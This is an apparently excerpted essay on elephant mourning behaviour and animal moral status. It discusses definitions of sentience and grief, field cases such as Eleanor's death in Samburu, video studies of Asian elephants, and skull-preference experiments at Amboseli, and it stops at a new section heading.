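# Elephant mourning and the moral status of animals whose inner life is uncertain

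## The question and the terms it depends on

Elephants approach the bodies and bones of their dead, smell and touch them, sometimes try to lift an animal that has just fallen, and sometimes return days later. Other mammals also respond to death, and biologists call the study of these responses across species comparative thanatology. Philosophers are also interested in the subject because many people take the behaviour as a sign that elephants grieve, and take grief as a sign that elephants matter morally, though both inferences are open to dispute.

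In November 1980 Joyce Poole, a biologist studying elephants in Kenya, found a female named Tonie alone on an open plain in the midday sun, with a dead newborn calf at her feet. As Poole recounts in *When Elephants Mourn*, Tonie nudged the calf with her foot, repeatedly tried to roll it over, and kept herself between the body and the vultures. By the next day she had stood there for more than twenty-four hours without food or water. Poole looked at her drooping ears, low head and dull eyes, and felt clearly for the first time that elephants grieve. Poole then fetched water from camp, although she knew that field scientists should leave their study animals alone. Tonie drank ninety litres. She was still driving off vultures the following morning, and left later that day.

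This scene raises three separate questions: what Tonie did, what she felt, if anything, and what Poole owed her. A patient observer can answer the first. On the second, Poole inferred grief from Tonie's posture and expression, but Tonie was also bleeding, still having contractions and badly short of water, and any of these might make an elephant hang her head. The third can be addressed before anyone knows whether Tonie was grieving, because if thirst feels bad to an elephant, that may be reason enough to bring her water.

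### Moral patients, sentience and welfare

A moral patient is a being to whom we can owe something for its own sake, whether or not it has duties itself. For example, a newborn baby has no duties to anyone, but a person who hurts it wrongs the baby and not only the parents. A parked car is not a moral patient, because someone who scratches it wrongs only the owner.

Many philosophers speak of "moral status" where others speak of moral patients. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, an animal has this status if its suffering gives us a moral reason, even a weak one, not to cause it, and if that reason is for the animal's own sake, regardless of the effects on anyone else. Immanuel Kant opposed cruelty to animals because he thought it could lead people to mistreat other people. His argument gives us a reason to be kind to an elephant, but only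 for the sake of humans. Similarly, if Poole had watered Tonie only to keep a research subject alive, she would have helped Tonie without treating her as a moral patient.

The term "moral patient" also doesn't specify how much moral weight a being has. Someone can accept that elephants are moral patients and still think that a human life counts for more than an elephant's, or that some human needs justify harming elephants.

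Sentience, as used here, is the capacity for felt experience that is good or bad for the one who has it. A dog that feels pain when it burns its paw is sentient. A smoke alarm is not, because it detects and responds to a fire without feeling anything. Sentience is narrower than having an inner life, which means having felt experience of any kind. A creature that saw colours and heard sounds but found none of it pleasant or unpleasant would have an inner life without being sentient. Grief requires much more than sentience, since an animal could feel pain, thirst and fear all its life and never miss a dead companion.

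Welfare is how well or badly a life goes for the one living it. An infected foot lowers an elephant's welfare even if its keeper never notices. The *Terrestrial Animal Health Code*, an international standard set by the World Organisation for Animal Health, defines welfare more practically as an animal's physical and mental state in relation to the conditions in which it lives and dies. Under the code, an animal has good welfare if it is healthy, comfortable, well nourished and safe, is not suffering from states such as pain, fear and distress, and can behave in the ways that matter for its body and mind.

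Philosophers do not define welfare as something only sentient beings can have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* allows that a plant's life may go well for the plant, though it would be odd to call the plant happy. If so, a being could have welfare without having any feelings. Whether we ought to care about that welfare is a question for theories of moral status.

### Three readings of "lacking a clear inner life"

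People who call an animal's inner life unclear, or doubt that it has one, can mean at least three things. The moral question has a different answer for each meaning, or at least needs a different kind of answer.

They may mean that the animal feels nothing. Tonie's nudging and guarding would then be the output of a very complicated mechanism that involves no distress. If we assume this, more fieldwork will not help with the moral question, because the assumption already settles whether the animal feels anything. We are left with the philosophical question of whether we can owe anything, for its own sake, to a being for whom nothing is ever pleasant or painful.

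They may instead mean that the animal might feel something, but the evidence does not settle whether it does. This is a statement about our knowledge, and the animal could still be suffering intensely. The moral question is then about risk. We may cause a great deal of suffering without noticing if we wrongly assume that the animal feels nothing, but if it turns out not to feel, our precautions will have used up some money, convenience or research for nothing. Evidence matters here because a new study can make feeling more or less likely and so change how much precaution is reasonable.

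Or they may mean that the animal feels but does not reflect on its feelings. It feels pain but does not think about the pain, or see itself as a creature with a past and a future. Such an elephant could be miserable beside a body without having any thoughts about misery or death. Newborn babies probably do not reflect on their feelings either, and most people still give them the highest moral status. Anyone who thinks that suffering is enough to make a being a moral patient will count this elephant as one. A philosopher who ties moral status to reasoning or self-awareness has to explain the status of babies as well as that of elephants.

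Arguments go wrong when they switch between these readings. Suppose someone argues that elephants cannot contemplate death, so they have no real inner life, so we owe them nothing. The premise is only about reflection, but the conclusion needs the much stronger claim that elephants feel nothing at all.

### Grief, mourning behaviour and King's definition

In this report, grief is a felt response to the loss of an individual to whom one was bonded, and mourning behaviour is how one acts after a death. In humans the two often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A man may wear black and weep at the funeral of an uncle he disliked, and a widow may go back to work on Monday while still grieving. A grief-like response is behaviour or bodily change after a death that resembles human grief. The term implies nothing about what the animal feels. *Evolutionary thanatology* (Anderson,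 Biro and Pettitt, 2018) uses similarly cautious wording when it describes some species' "grief-like reactions to the loss of attachment figures".

Not everyone keeps to these distinctions, and some disagreements about elephants are partly about words. *Rare Video Shows Elephants 'Mourning' Matriarch's Death* (Parker, 2016) quotes two scientists who seem to contradict each other. Shifra Goldenberg, who had filmed elephants inspecting the remains of a dead female in northern Kenya, would not say that they were mourning, because "that would be to know what they are thinking." The anthropologist Barbara King had no doubt that elephants grieve, and thought that nobody needs to know what they are thinking to say so. Goldenberg used "mourning" for a state of mind, which she declined to infer, while King relied on a definition that an outside observer can apply.

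King had set out that two-part definition in 2013 in Scientific American's *When Animals Mourn*. First, two or more animals choose to spend time together beyond what survival requires, so foraging or mating together is not enough. Second, when one of them dies, the survivor departs from its normal routine. It may eat or sleep less, take on a posture or expression that suggests depression or agitation, or generally fail to thrive. When both conditions hold, King thinks researchers "may strongly suspect grief".

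The second part can be applied only by someone who knows how the survivor normally behaves. In *Animal mourning*, King (2016) asks for changes that last for hours, days or weeks, judged by a person who already knows the survivor's daily habits. An hour of observation or a striking photograph is not enough. In Scientific American's *How to Identify Grief in Animals*, King applies this standard to a widely circulated photograph of chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Cameroon, standing silent and still as staff carried away the body of a chimpanzee named Dorothy. Intense curiosity could look the same. King found evidence of grief instead in the sanctuary's report that some of Dorothy's closest companions had touched her or screamed just after she died.

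The definition also excludes some behaviour that looks like grief. Baboon and chimpanzee mothers sometimes carry a dead infant for days, weeks or months. At Guassa in Ethiopia, a gelada, a monkey related to baboons, mated while still holding her dead infant. Her behaviour does not meet King's second condition, because she carried on with her ordinary life. King concludes only that the behaviour falls outside the definition, not that the gelada felt no grief. A wild animal that stops feeding or watching for predators may soon die, so natural selection may have favoured animals that show little sign of grief, whatever they feel.

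So the definition can miss real grief. It can probably also count an animal as grieving when it isn't, since an animal that did everything with one companion will have to change its routine when that companion dies, however it feels. King accepts that such mistakes are possible, but argues that we make the same inference about people. When someone becomes withdrawn after the death of a close friend, we assume grief, and we are usually right. She also does not require the animal to understand that death is final, so she treats grief separately from the concept of death.

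King herself raises a more awkward problem. A mother who feeds and protects an infant is doing what its survival requires, so strictly she does not meet the first condition, yet bereaved mothers are among the strongest candidates for grief. Tonie, for example, changed her routine about as much as an elephant can, but she had no history of freely chosen companionship with her calf, which was dead when Poole found it on the day of its birth. King calls the definition imperfect and expects later research to refine it. It seems best to use the definition to sort stronger reports from weaker ones, not to test for feeling.

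### Proximate and ultimate explanation

If an animal shows a marked response to a death, there are two ways to explain it. A proximate explanation gives the mechanism that produces the behaviour now, while an ultimate explanation gives the reason evolution favoured it.

Many ants, for example, carry their dead out of the nest. The proximate explanation is that decomposing bodies give off oleic acid, and the smell triggers the removal. Nautilus' *How Animals Understand Death* (2025) reports that if a living ant is dabbed with oleic acid, its nestmates carry it out even as it struggles. The ultimate explanation is disease, which Anderson and colleagues note is a serious risk in a crowded, enclosed colony. Removing the dead reduces that risk even if the ants know nothing about disease.

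The ants' behaviour is an instinct, meaning a disposition that develops reliably in a species without being taught. A response can have an evolutionary explanation without being as mechanical as this one, because feelings can be part of a proximate mechanism. Human hunger, for example, has an obvious evolutionary purpose and is still unpleasant.

The psychologist John Archer, whom King quotes in her Scientific American article, suggests that grief may likewise be a drawback of something useful. When two attached animals are separated, their distress makes them search for each other, which often reunites them. After a death, the distress still comes, even though the search cannot succeed. This would explain why evolution has not removed grief, but it would not show whether a particular elephant feels it.

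### How elephants live

Readers need some knowledge of elephant society to follow studies of how elephants respond to their dead. The basic unit is the family. *A pachyderm perfume* (von Dürckheim, Hoffman and colleagues, 2022) describes an African elephant family as one to twenty adult females, usually related, and their young. Females normally stay for life and males leave at about fourteen. Asian elephants also live in groups of related females and young.

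A matriarch, usually the oldest and largest female, leads the family. She knows where to find food and water and coordinates the group's defence. When she dies, the family may split up, and it does not always follow the next oldest female, as *Ovarian cycle activity varies with respect to age and social status* reports. If her family behaves differently after her death, the reason could be grief, but it could also be the practical loss of a leader.

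Families also divide and merge. A mother may go off with only her own young, or several families may join and later separate. Biologists call this a fission–fusion society. An elephant therefore has relationships with close kin, familiar neighbours and near strangers, any of whom may come across its body after it dies. A researcher who wants to know whether elephants respond more strongly to their own relatives has to know who the visitors are, which takes years of following the same population.

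Elephant calves depend on others for years. *Demographic Variables for Wild Asian Elephants Using Longitudinal Observations* reports that calves in the population it studied usually nursed until about age four, when a sibling was born, and that a few nursed until five or later. *Short-term and delayed effects of mother death on calf mortality* (Lahdenperä, Mar and Lummaa, 2015) adds that young Asian elephants rely on their mothers and other family members for survival, learning and social support. A young orphan may grow thin or die because it has lost its mother's milk and protection, so poor condition after a mother's death is, by itself, weak evidence of grief.

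Elephants learn about one another largely by smell and touch. They have about 2,000 working genes for smell receptors, more than any other known mammal. Von Dürckheim and her team swabbed 113 wild elephants in Malawi and found that their secretions differed chemically between individuals and between family groups. Touch matters as much as smell. *The functional anatomy of elephant trunk whiskers* reports that the nerve that carries touch from the trunk is far thicker than the nerves for sight or hearing.

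Elephants greet each other by reaching the trunk towards the mouth, the genitals or the temporal glands, which lie between the eye and the ear. An elephant that runs its trunk over a dead elephant is thus doing much what it would do to a living one after time apart. The touch looks like a caress to a human and may be one, but it is also how an elephant finds out who is there. Von Dürckheim and colleagues note that the temporal glands of African females secrete both when the animals are distressed and when separated groups reunite. An observer who sees the glands streaming beside a carcass therefore cannot conclude from this alone that the elephant is upset.

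## Field observations of elephants at their dead

Most of what biologists know about how elephants behave around their dead comes from people who happened to be nearby when an elephant died, or who later found other elephants standing at the body. These observers usually knew little about how the visiting elephants were connected to the dead one. The death of a matriarch named Eleanor in northern Kenya in October 2003 is an exception. Researchers knew the elephants there by sight and had years of records of which ones spent time together. Three of the females that came near Eleanor were wearing GPS collars.

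### The death of Eleanor

Save the Elephants has a research station in Samburu National Reserve, where its staff can recognise about 900 individual elephants. They name the families by theme, and Eleanor led the family called the First Ladies. She had given birth to a female calf in late April. *Behavioural reactions of elephants towards a dying and deceased matriarch* (Douglas-Hamilton, Bhalla and colleagues, 2006) describes the week she died.

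An association index indicates how well each visitor knew Eleanor. It is the number of sightings in which two elephants were together, divided by the number that included at least one of them. The index ranges from 0 for two elephants never seen together to 1 for two always seen together. In records from 1998 to 2002, Eleanor scored between 0.62 and 0.89 with the other females of her family. Her closest companions were Mary (0.89) and Maya (0.88), who was probably her daughter. Eleanor scored between 0.04 and 0.10 with the females from other families who later came to her body.

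At 6:14 pm on 10 October, Eleanor was dragging a swollen trunk along the ground. She had a broken tusk and scrapes on one ear and one leg, probably from an earlier fall. Seven minutes later she collapsed. Grace, the matriarch of the Virtues family (index 0.10), reached her within about two minutes, with her tail raised and her temporal glands streaming. Grace sniffed Eleanor, touched her with trunk and foot, and used her tusks to lift Eleanor back onto her feet. Eleanor stood for about eight seconds before she fell again. Grace kept calling, pushing and trying to lift her. The rest of the Virtues left, but Grace stayed for at least another hour as night fell. By then Maya was 1.5 km away, walking away from the river as elephants there usually do in the evening, and she probably didn't know that Eleanor was down.

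Eleanor died at about eleven the next morning. Maya was 360 metres away at the time and spent the next seven hours in the area, at one point coming within ten metres of the body. Maui, from the Hawaiian Islands family (0.07), approached hesitantly. She sniffed and touched the body, tasted the tip of her trunk, and held one foot in the air above Eleanor. Then she pulled at the body with her foot and trunk and stood over it, rocking. Maui did all of this in just under eight minutes.

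On the third day rangers cut out the tusks. Maya was beside the body again by three in the afternoon. Grace came back too, this time with her family, and stood quietly without the agitation of the first evening. At five o'clock Eleanor's calf, now almost six months old, nuzzled her mother's body, wandered about, tried to suckle from other young calves, and went back to her mother. Twelve minutes later a family called the Biblical Towns pushed the First Ladies away and sniffed the carcass, but the calf stayed. The Biblical Towns left that night and were not recorded near the site again that year. The researchers suggest that this family was partly curious and partly asserting its dominance over another family that had something interesting.

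By the fourth day lions, hyenas, jackals and vultures had found the carcass, and there is no sign that Maya came closer than 600 metres. On the fifth day her collar recorded her within ten metres of it for an hour and a half, but nobody was there to see what she did. On the sixth day, with the lions still close by, Sage of the Spice Girls (0.05) sniffed and touched the remains for three minutes. The First Ladies were more than 4 km away all day. On the seventh day they came within 500 metres for about half an hour.

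Observers saw Eleanor's calf seven more times with Maya and Eleanor's older offspring. The calf tried to suckle from females that had milk, but observers never saw one feed her. She disappeared within three months, apparently because she had starved. Her behaviour at the body is hard to interpret, because a calf would keep returning to her mother's body whether she missed her mother or was simply hungry and had always found milk there.

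Eleanor was still alive when Grace tried to lift her, although Grace's behaviour is sometimes described as mourning. Douglas-Hamilton and colleagues also mention earlier cases from Manyara in Tanzania, where apparently unrelated families guarded and helped living elephants that scientists had darted. Lifting and guarding may therefore be a response to any elephant lying helpless on the ground, and may not require the helper to have any idea of death.

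The researchers conclude that elephants may share emotions such as compassion with humans. They point out that evolution fairly easily explains help between relatives, who share genes, but that help for outsiders is harder to explain unless the favour is likely to be returned. Grace's efforts to help an outsider are therefore more interesting, but they do not show what she felt. A tendency to help any fallen elephant could have evolved because most elephants that fall nearby are relatives, and it could work with or without compassion.

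### What the GPS collars recorded

Five families, including her own, visited Eleanor while she was dying or dead, and members of all five sniffed and touched her. This is good evidence that elephants investigate the bodies of animals they rarely spent time with. It is slightly weaker evidence that they investigate the bodies of non-relatives, because an association index measures time spent together rather than kinship, though the researchers also had no sign that the other four families were related to hers.

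The collars add a second finding. They recorded each animal's position once an hour, which gives 163 hours for each of the three females.

| Female and family | Index with Eleanor | Hours within 500 m of the carcass | Hours between 500 m and 2.5 km | Hours beyond 2.5 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya, First Ladies | 0.88 | 31 | 69 | 63 |
| Jerusalem, Biblical Towns | 0.04 | 15 | 35 | 113 |
| Rosemary, Spice Girls | 0.05 | 5 | 54 | 104 |

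Maya was the only one of the three elephants who had been close to Eleanor, and she stayed near her twice as long as Jerusalem did and six times as long as Rosemary did. Elephants came to look whether or not they had been close to Eleanor, but the close companion stayed longer, which a count of visiting families would not have shown.

Douglas-Hamilton and colleagues report that Maya's 31 hours were significantly more than the average of 17 for the three females. They used a chi-squared test, which divides the squared difference between the observed and expected counts by the expected count. The result is (31 − 17)² ÷ 17, or about 11.5, and anything above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level.

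The test counts every hour as separate evidence, but an elephant near a carcass at two o'clock will probably still be near it at three. Maya's seven hours in the area on the second day are therefore closer to one visit than to seven independent choices. If four consecutive hours carried only as much information as one independent reading, for example, the statistic would fall to about 2.9 and would no longer be significant. Nobody knows the right correction for these data, but the true significance must be weaker than the published figure.

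The comparison also included only three elephants. Even with perfect statistics, the collars could show only that Maya stayed longer than Jerusalem and Rosemary, and she might have had other reasons to be there. The place seems to have been near the river, where elephants spend part of the day anyway. During all nineteen hours that Maya was within a kilometre of Jerusalem, both were also within a kilometre of the carcass. The body could have drawn them together, or both families could have liked that stretch of river. Comparing these movements with Maya's tracks from the weeks before Eleanor collapsed would help to separate the two explanations, but the paper does not do this.

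I still think the attachment probably mattered, because 31 hours is much longer than 5 and Maya returned even when lions were at the carcass. But this evidence comes from only one elephant.

### Other carcasses in Africa

Shifra Goldenberg, who filmed elephants at the remains of a dead female in Samburu, later reviewed the published field accounts with George Wittemyer, who had helped study Eleanor's death. They found 32 original observations from 12 sources across Africa, according to San Diego Zoo Wildlife Alliance's *Researchers Study Elephants’ Unique Interactions with Their Dead*. The elephants most often approached, touched and examined the body. They also called, and tried to lift or pull elephants that had only just died. They took an interest even in long-decayed bodies and in dead elephants they had not been close to.

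The review makes it unlikely that Eleanor's visitors were an isolated case. But the earlier observers used different methods, so the review can show which behaviours they mentioned most often but not how often elephants in general behave that way. The sample of thirty-two is also small for a whole continent.

Goldenberg and Wittemyer added their own observations from Samburu, where elephants returned to carcasses, stood still beside them and interacted more than usual with other elephants nearby. A young female's temporal glands streamed where her mother's carcass lay. Goldenberg thought this might reflect heightened emotion, but said the elephants' motives were hard to know and clearly varied between individuals. Wittemyer said the behaviour "so clearly indicates advanced feeling". These glands also stream at reunions, so Goldenberg's more cautious wording seems better.

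The two researchers also offer an explanation that does not depend on grief. An elephant at a carcass may be updating its knowledge of who is still around, as it does when it greets a living elephant after time apart. That would explain why elephants that barely knew the dead one are interested in the carcass. It explains Maya's long stays less well, since she could presumably identify Eleanor with a single sniff.

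*Investigation of a fresh African elephant carcass by conspecifics* (Merte, Gough and Schulte, 2009) gives a less touching picture. In January 2005, a 41-year-old male in Addo Elephant National Park, South Africa, was severely wounded in a fight, and park staff put him down near a waterhole. About sixty elephants were there at the time but scattered into the bush. From fifteen minutes to two and a half hours after the death, two researchers recorded everything that happened at the carcass and noted every minute which five elephants were nearest.

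Thirty elephants approached the dead male, but only fifteen touched the body or investigated it by smell. Three young males, none related to him through the female line, accounted for 83% of the 307 behaviours the researchers counted. The youngest, aged ten, was mainly interested in the wounds. The two older ones sat on the carcass, straddled it and mounted it, eleven times in all. The ten adult females in the area hardly came near, perhaps because the males were in the way. Family groups, including the dead male's birth family, examined the carcass in later weeks.

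Merte and colleagues suggest that the males were gathering information about a rival, displaying dominance or trying to get a response from him. Male elephants live in a dominance hierarchy, so the death of a large male matters to the others whether or not they miss him. In a one-minute clip, a male laying his trunk on the body could easily have looked like mourning.

The Addo record is also valuable because, unlike most accounts, it gives the proportion of elephants that did very little. Half of those that approached the body neither touched nor sniffed it, and the most active animals were not related to the dead male. These proportions may not hold elsewhere, since the record covers one carcass in a small fenced park, after a violent death and with people around.

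### Asian elephants on video

Asian elephants live mostly in forest, where they are hard to watch for long. Pokharel, Sharma and Sukumar (2022), in *Viewing the rare through public lenses*, therefore searched YouTube for phrases such as "elephant reactions to death". They found 58 videos and kept the 39 that showed Asian elephants responding to a dying or dead elephant. Because several videos showed the same event, the 39 covered 24 cases, and the researchers added one from their own archive. Fifteen of the 25 cases were from India, six from Sri Lanka, three from Thailand and one from Germany. Four-fifths involved wild elephants, and almost half of the dying or dead animals were calves.

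Elephants touched the body in 21 of the 25 cases, guarded it or kept vigil in 22, and tried to lift, support or pull it in ten. These figures are similar to what observers have described in Africa. "Guarding" included simply staying close, so the elephants may not have been defending the body in all 22 cases. In six cases, elephants charged at people or threatened them in other ways.

Some of the behaviour would look brutal without context. Three mothers repeatedly kicked their dying or dead calves, one of them about twelve times. The authors compare this with another video, in which a mother kicked a newborn that was not breathing, apparently to revive it. It seems sensible to read the other mothers' kicks as a form of care too, even though they were not gentle.

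Human interference seriously complicated the observations. Only six cases showed no obvious interference. Eleven involved direct disturbance, such as traffic, villagers, safari vehicles or people removing the body. Three involved rescue attempts, and five involved fences or elephant handlers. Most of the responding elephants spread their ears and raised their tails, but Pokharel and colleagues could not tell whether the elephants were reacting to the corpse or to the humans. Commentary and music also covered the elephants' calls in some videos.

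The clips ran from 19 seconds to six minutes and averaged a little over two minutes, while the collars tracked Maya for a week. A two-minute clip can show that an elephant touched a body but not whether she had just arrived, whether she stayed, or whether she ate normally that evening. It therefore can't show grief by King's definition, which requires a lasting change from the survivor's usual routine.

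In Live Science's *Do animals grieve?*, Pokharel says that a human viewer can clearly see some kind of grief in the videos of female elephants carrying dead newborns, but that she does not know whether scientists can call it grief yet.

### Carrying dead calves

Five of the 25 video cases showed an adult female carrying a dead calf, a behaviour that biologists know much better from primates and whales. The females gripped the calf's leg or trunk with their own trunk and mouth, and other members of the herd were usually with them. Some put the body down to feed and picked it up again when they moved on. All five bodies had begun to decompose, so Pokharel and colleagues estimate that females may carry dead calves for days or weeks. Nobody followed a carrier from start to finish, and the researchers could only guess that the females were the mothers.

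Researchers have considered several explanations for a mother elephant's attachment to her dead calf. A dead calf still looks and smells like a live one for a while, so it may continue to trigger maternal behaviour. Hormones that bond a mother to her newborn may keep her attached to the body. She may not understand that the calf is dead, and may treat it as a live calf that won't respond. Or she may be showing a grief-like response. These explanations can overlap, since a mother with strong maternal hormones and no concept of death could still be distressed.

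The paper also suggests that the unusual way animals hold dead young may hint at some awareness that the young can no longer move. I don't think this works well for elephants. A monkey mother carries her live infant every day, so it means something if she starts to drag it by one arm. Elephant calves walk from an early age and their mothers rarely carry them, so there is no normal grip to compare with. But this also means that an elephant carrying a dead calf is not just continuing a habit, so the behaviour needs another explanation.

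In September 2025, the photographer Federico Veronesi was following elephants along the dry bed of the Huab River in Namibia when he noticed strange drag marks in the sand. He then saw a female with a dead calf hanging between her tusk and trunk. In 2026 his picture of her won Wildlife Photographer of the Year, a competition run by the Natural History Museum in London. Popular Science's *Powerful image of a grieving elephant wins Wildlife Photographer of the Year* (2026) quotes Kathy Moran, who chaired the jury, as calling the picture "proof that animals have cognition".

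The elephant was carrying another female's calf, though many people assumed it was her own. The titles of Euronews' *Una elefanta y su cría muerta* ("a female elephant and her dead calf", 2026) and Barnes' *Photographer Shares the Emotional Story Behind an Elephant Carrying Its Stillborn Calf* (2026) both made this assumption. *O que as imagens de uma elefanta carregando um filhote morto revelam* (Gerretsen, 2026) quotes Christin Winter of Elephant Human Relations Aid, an organisation that works with Namibia's desert elephants. Winter said that the female, now fourteen, had lost her own calf two years earlier, and that people had since seen her carrying other mothers' stillborn calves on four occasions.

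Winter suggested that the female might be processing the loss of her own calf, or that the loss might have traumatised her so that she reacts this way whenever a calf dies. Winter also suggested that the female might have been protecting the body from predators. Veronesi thought the female seemed to be trying to reconnect with the calf she had lost.

The true story is in some ways sadder than the one in the headlines, but it is more complicated as evidence. The female had no bond with this calf, which was stillborn, so if she was grieving, it was probably for a different one. She may instead have an unusually strong urge to handle newborns, and mothers keep her away from live calves but not dead ones. Four occasions involving one female aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. To test Winter's idea, observers would need to record every stillbirth in the population and see whether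 females who had lost a calf picked up the bodies more often than females who hadn't. This might be feasible with about 150 desert elephants in the region, but it would take many years.

The case also shows how much the interpretation of a picture depends on knowing the animal. Veronesi followed the herd for several hours but learned only afterwards that the calf was not hers.

### Branches, mud and reported burials

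The idea that elephants bury their dead goes further than these observations, because burial suggests a purpose. Nachiketha Sharma, who co-wrote the video study, told Live Science that elephants sometimes cover bodies with mud, branches or leaves. Pokharel described a dead Asian elephant she found on a riverbank in India in 2013. Nothing grew at that spot, yet branches and leaves surrounded the body, and two females came and walked around it. The scene reminded Pokharel of a Hindu funeral, in which people walk around the dead.

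Pokharel thought elephants might have brought the branches, but inferred this from what lay on the ground. Even if they did, covering a body could be a practical way to avoid attracting predators, as Sharma notes. A herd with young calves would have good reason to do that, whether or not it was mourning.

In 2024 Parveen Kaswan and Akashdeep Roy described five dead calves found buried in drainage ditches on tea estates in northern Bengal, with their legs pointing upwards. They argued that the herds had carried the calves there and buried them. They based this largely on the position and condition of the bodies, along with photographs, field notes and post-mortem reports.

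A less remarkable explanation is an attempted rescue, which could leave behind something that looks like a grave. A calf that falls into a narrow ditch may end up on its back and be unable to turn over, and adults trying to reach it could trample the edges and bring the soil down on top of it. In one of the cases that Pokharel and colleagues collected, a calf fell into a trench, an adult female and other herd members tried to pull it out, and the calf later died.

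If elephants carry dead calves to ditches, we would expect some of the buried calves to have died of causes unrelated to the ditch. We would also expect to find drag marks or tracks leading to it. If the calves fell in, their injuries should fit a fall or suffocation. Film of a herd moving soil over a calf that was already dead would be much better evidence than injuries or tracks. Without such film, deliberate burial is possible but a poor basis for claims about what elephants understand.

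### How far anecdotes and videos can be trusted

A single good record can establish that a behavior occurs. Sage's visit shows that an elephant will sometimes examine the remains of a near stranger with lions close by. Pokharel and colleagues point out that the discovery of tool use in chimpanzees also began with field notes and anecdotes, so it would be silly to dismiss such records because they are rare.

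Published accounts are much less useful for judging how common a behaviour is. Suppose elephants come across a hundred carcasses and stop at twenty of them. If observers publish half of the stops but only one in forty of the other encounters, readers will find ten accounts of elephants that stopped and two of elephants that walked past. They will conclude that elephants nearly always stop, when elephants usually don't. These numbers are invented, but the bias is surely real, since few people upload a video of an elephant ignoring a corpse.

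The video study had two sources of selection bias. The people filming chose what to record and upload, and the researchers then kept only videos that showed a response. Elephants touched the body in 21 of 25 cases, so touching is common among elephants filmed responding to a death. This figure can't be used to estimate how many elephants would touch a body if they came across one.

The other weakness is that most accounts have no baseline. Live Science describes African elephants gathering over corpses in silence, with their heads low and their trunks resting on the ground. An elephant dozing on its feet can look much the same. Elephants also routinely sniff and touch living companions and investigate unfamiliar things. To know how elephants respond specifically to their dead, we would need to see how the same animals behave towards a sleeping elephant, a dead buffalo or a strange object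 in the same place. Field observers can't usually arrange this, but experimenters have partly done so by placing elephant skulls and ivory beside other objects and timing how long elephants spent with each.

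## Experiments with bones, bodies and recorded calls

Karen McComb, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, tested elephants' interest in remains with Lucy Baker and Cynthia Moss in Amboseli National Park in Kenya. They put out several objects at once and watched which one the elephants preferred. They published the results online in October 2005.

### Skulls and ivory at Amboseli

Researchers already knew that elephants handle bones. In one study of how carcasses decompose, elephants carried a skull as far as 100 metres from where the animal had died. Iain Douglas-Hamilton had also tried rough experiments with remains about thirty years before McComb's.

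McComb's team worked with wild family groups. *Staring death in the face* (Gonçalves, Hattori and Adachi, 2022) reports that the team placed three objects in a line, one metre apart, 25 to 30 metres from the nearest elephants. They randomised the order for each trial so that a habit of going to the middle object, for example, would not look like a preference for elephant bone. They also dried and treated all the bones, because elephants depend heavily on smell and might otherwise have gone to the freshest one. The team then compared how much the elephants approached and handled each object.

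There were three sets of objects, and each addressed a different question:

- An elephant skull, a piece of ivory and a piece of wood tested whether elephants care more about elephant remains than about an ordinary natural object.
- The skulls of an elephant, a buffalo and a rhinoceros tested whether they care more about their own species than about other large mammals.
- The skulls of three matriarchs tested whether a family cares more about its own dead leader than about other dead elephants.

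In the first set, the elephants were much more interested in the ivory than in the skull or the wood. In the second, they were more interested in the elephant skull than in the buffalo and rhinoceros skulls. University of Sussex's *Research shows elephants “remember” the dead* describes them sniffing the skulls and especially the ivory, feeling them with their trunks, then gently rolling or stroking them with their feet. In the third set, families showed no greater interest in the skull of their own matriarch than in the other skulls.

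Shifra Goldenberg and George Wittemyer, whose review of carcass visits appears above, later ran an informal test in which they offered wild elephants the bones of elephants, giraffes and buffalo. The elephant bones attracted the most interest. Captive elephants have behaved similarly, so the preference for elephant remains is probably real and not limited to the Amboseli families.

### The size of the skulls

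Gonçalves and colleagues raise a problem with the second set. An elephant skull is roughly twice the size of a rhinoceros skull, and McComb's team could not match them for size. A bigger object is easier to notice and takes longer to feel with a trunk. Elephants might therefore spend more time on an elephant skull even if they don't care what species it came from.

The elephants preferred a piece of ivory to a larger elephant skull, so they were not simply going to the largest object. But they may have chosen ivory for another reason, and size could still explain why they preferred elephant skulls to smaller ones. A better test would compare a young elephant's skull with an adult rhinoceros skull of about the same size. If elephants still chose the elephant skull, size could not be the reason.

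McComb attributes the elephants' interest in ivory to its familiarity. Elephants sometimes touch each other's tusks when they socialise, and a tusk looks and feels much the same after its owner dies. A bare skull is less familiar because it has no skin, ears or trunk. This explains the results well, but it also makes them weaker evidence of mourning. An elephant could be drawn to ivory because it feels like part of a living elephant, without knowing that its owner is dead.

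### No preference for relatives

The Amboseli families were no more interested in the skull of their own matriarch than in the skulls of two other matriarchs. This result bears most directly on grief. If elephants handle bones because they miss the dead, a family should presumably be more interested in the skull of the leader it had followed for years.

Each of the three skulls came from a relative of one of the study families, so the same skull could be a relative's in one trial and an outsider's in another. If one skull was unusually large or interesting, it would attract every family, which would not look like a preference for relatives.

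But this also means that only three families could be tested with their own matriarch's skull, so a real preference would be easy to miss. Suppose we record only which skull each family goes to first. A family choosing at random has a one in three chance of picking its own matriarch, so all three families would do so in 1 of 27 experiments, or about 4% of the time. At least two of the three would do so about 26% of the time, so only a perfect score would be convincing. Now suppose families really do go to their own matriarch's skull first 60% of the time. All three would do so in only about 22% of experiments (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), so we would miss this fairly strong preference nearly four times in five. McComb's team used a more sensitive measure, comparing the amount of interest and not just the first choice, but three families is still very few.

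Cleaning the bones may also explain the result. Living elephants identify each other largely by smell, and drying and treating the skulls may have removed any individual scent. The team had to do this to compare species fairly, but scent may have been the families' only way to tell which skull was their matriarch's. If so, the result doesn't show that they were indifferent to her.

The elephants may also have known the other two matriarchs well, because Amboseli families meet and mix. If so, the experiment compared the family's own matriarch with others they knew, and the difference in interest might have been small even if the elephants recognised all three.

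The experiment also does not rule out that elephants can recognise a relative's bones but are no more interested in them than in any others. McComb left open whether elephants might recognise a familiar individual's tusks by touch or smell. The test for relatives used the matriarchs' skulls without ivory, although ivory was what interested elephants most. An obvious next step would be to repeat the test with relatives' uncleaned tusks.

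The responses to Eleanor's death, described in the previous section, are consistent with these findings. Maya, her close companion, stayed near her much longer than two less familiar females did, but Eleanor's body was fresh and still had its smell, skin and shape. Elephants could respond to a dead companion for days and still, years later, treat her skull like any other elephant's.

The negative result undermines a popular story, in which elephants travel to the bones of their relatives to pay their respects. According to the University of Sussex, McComb expects elephants to stop at the remains of relatives that died nearby because they are interested in elephant bones in general. A family that uses the same land for decades will come across many of its own dead. A researcher who knows whose bones they are may think a daughter is visiting her mother, when she is examining the skull as she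 would any other elephant's.

### Playing back the voice of a dead elephant

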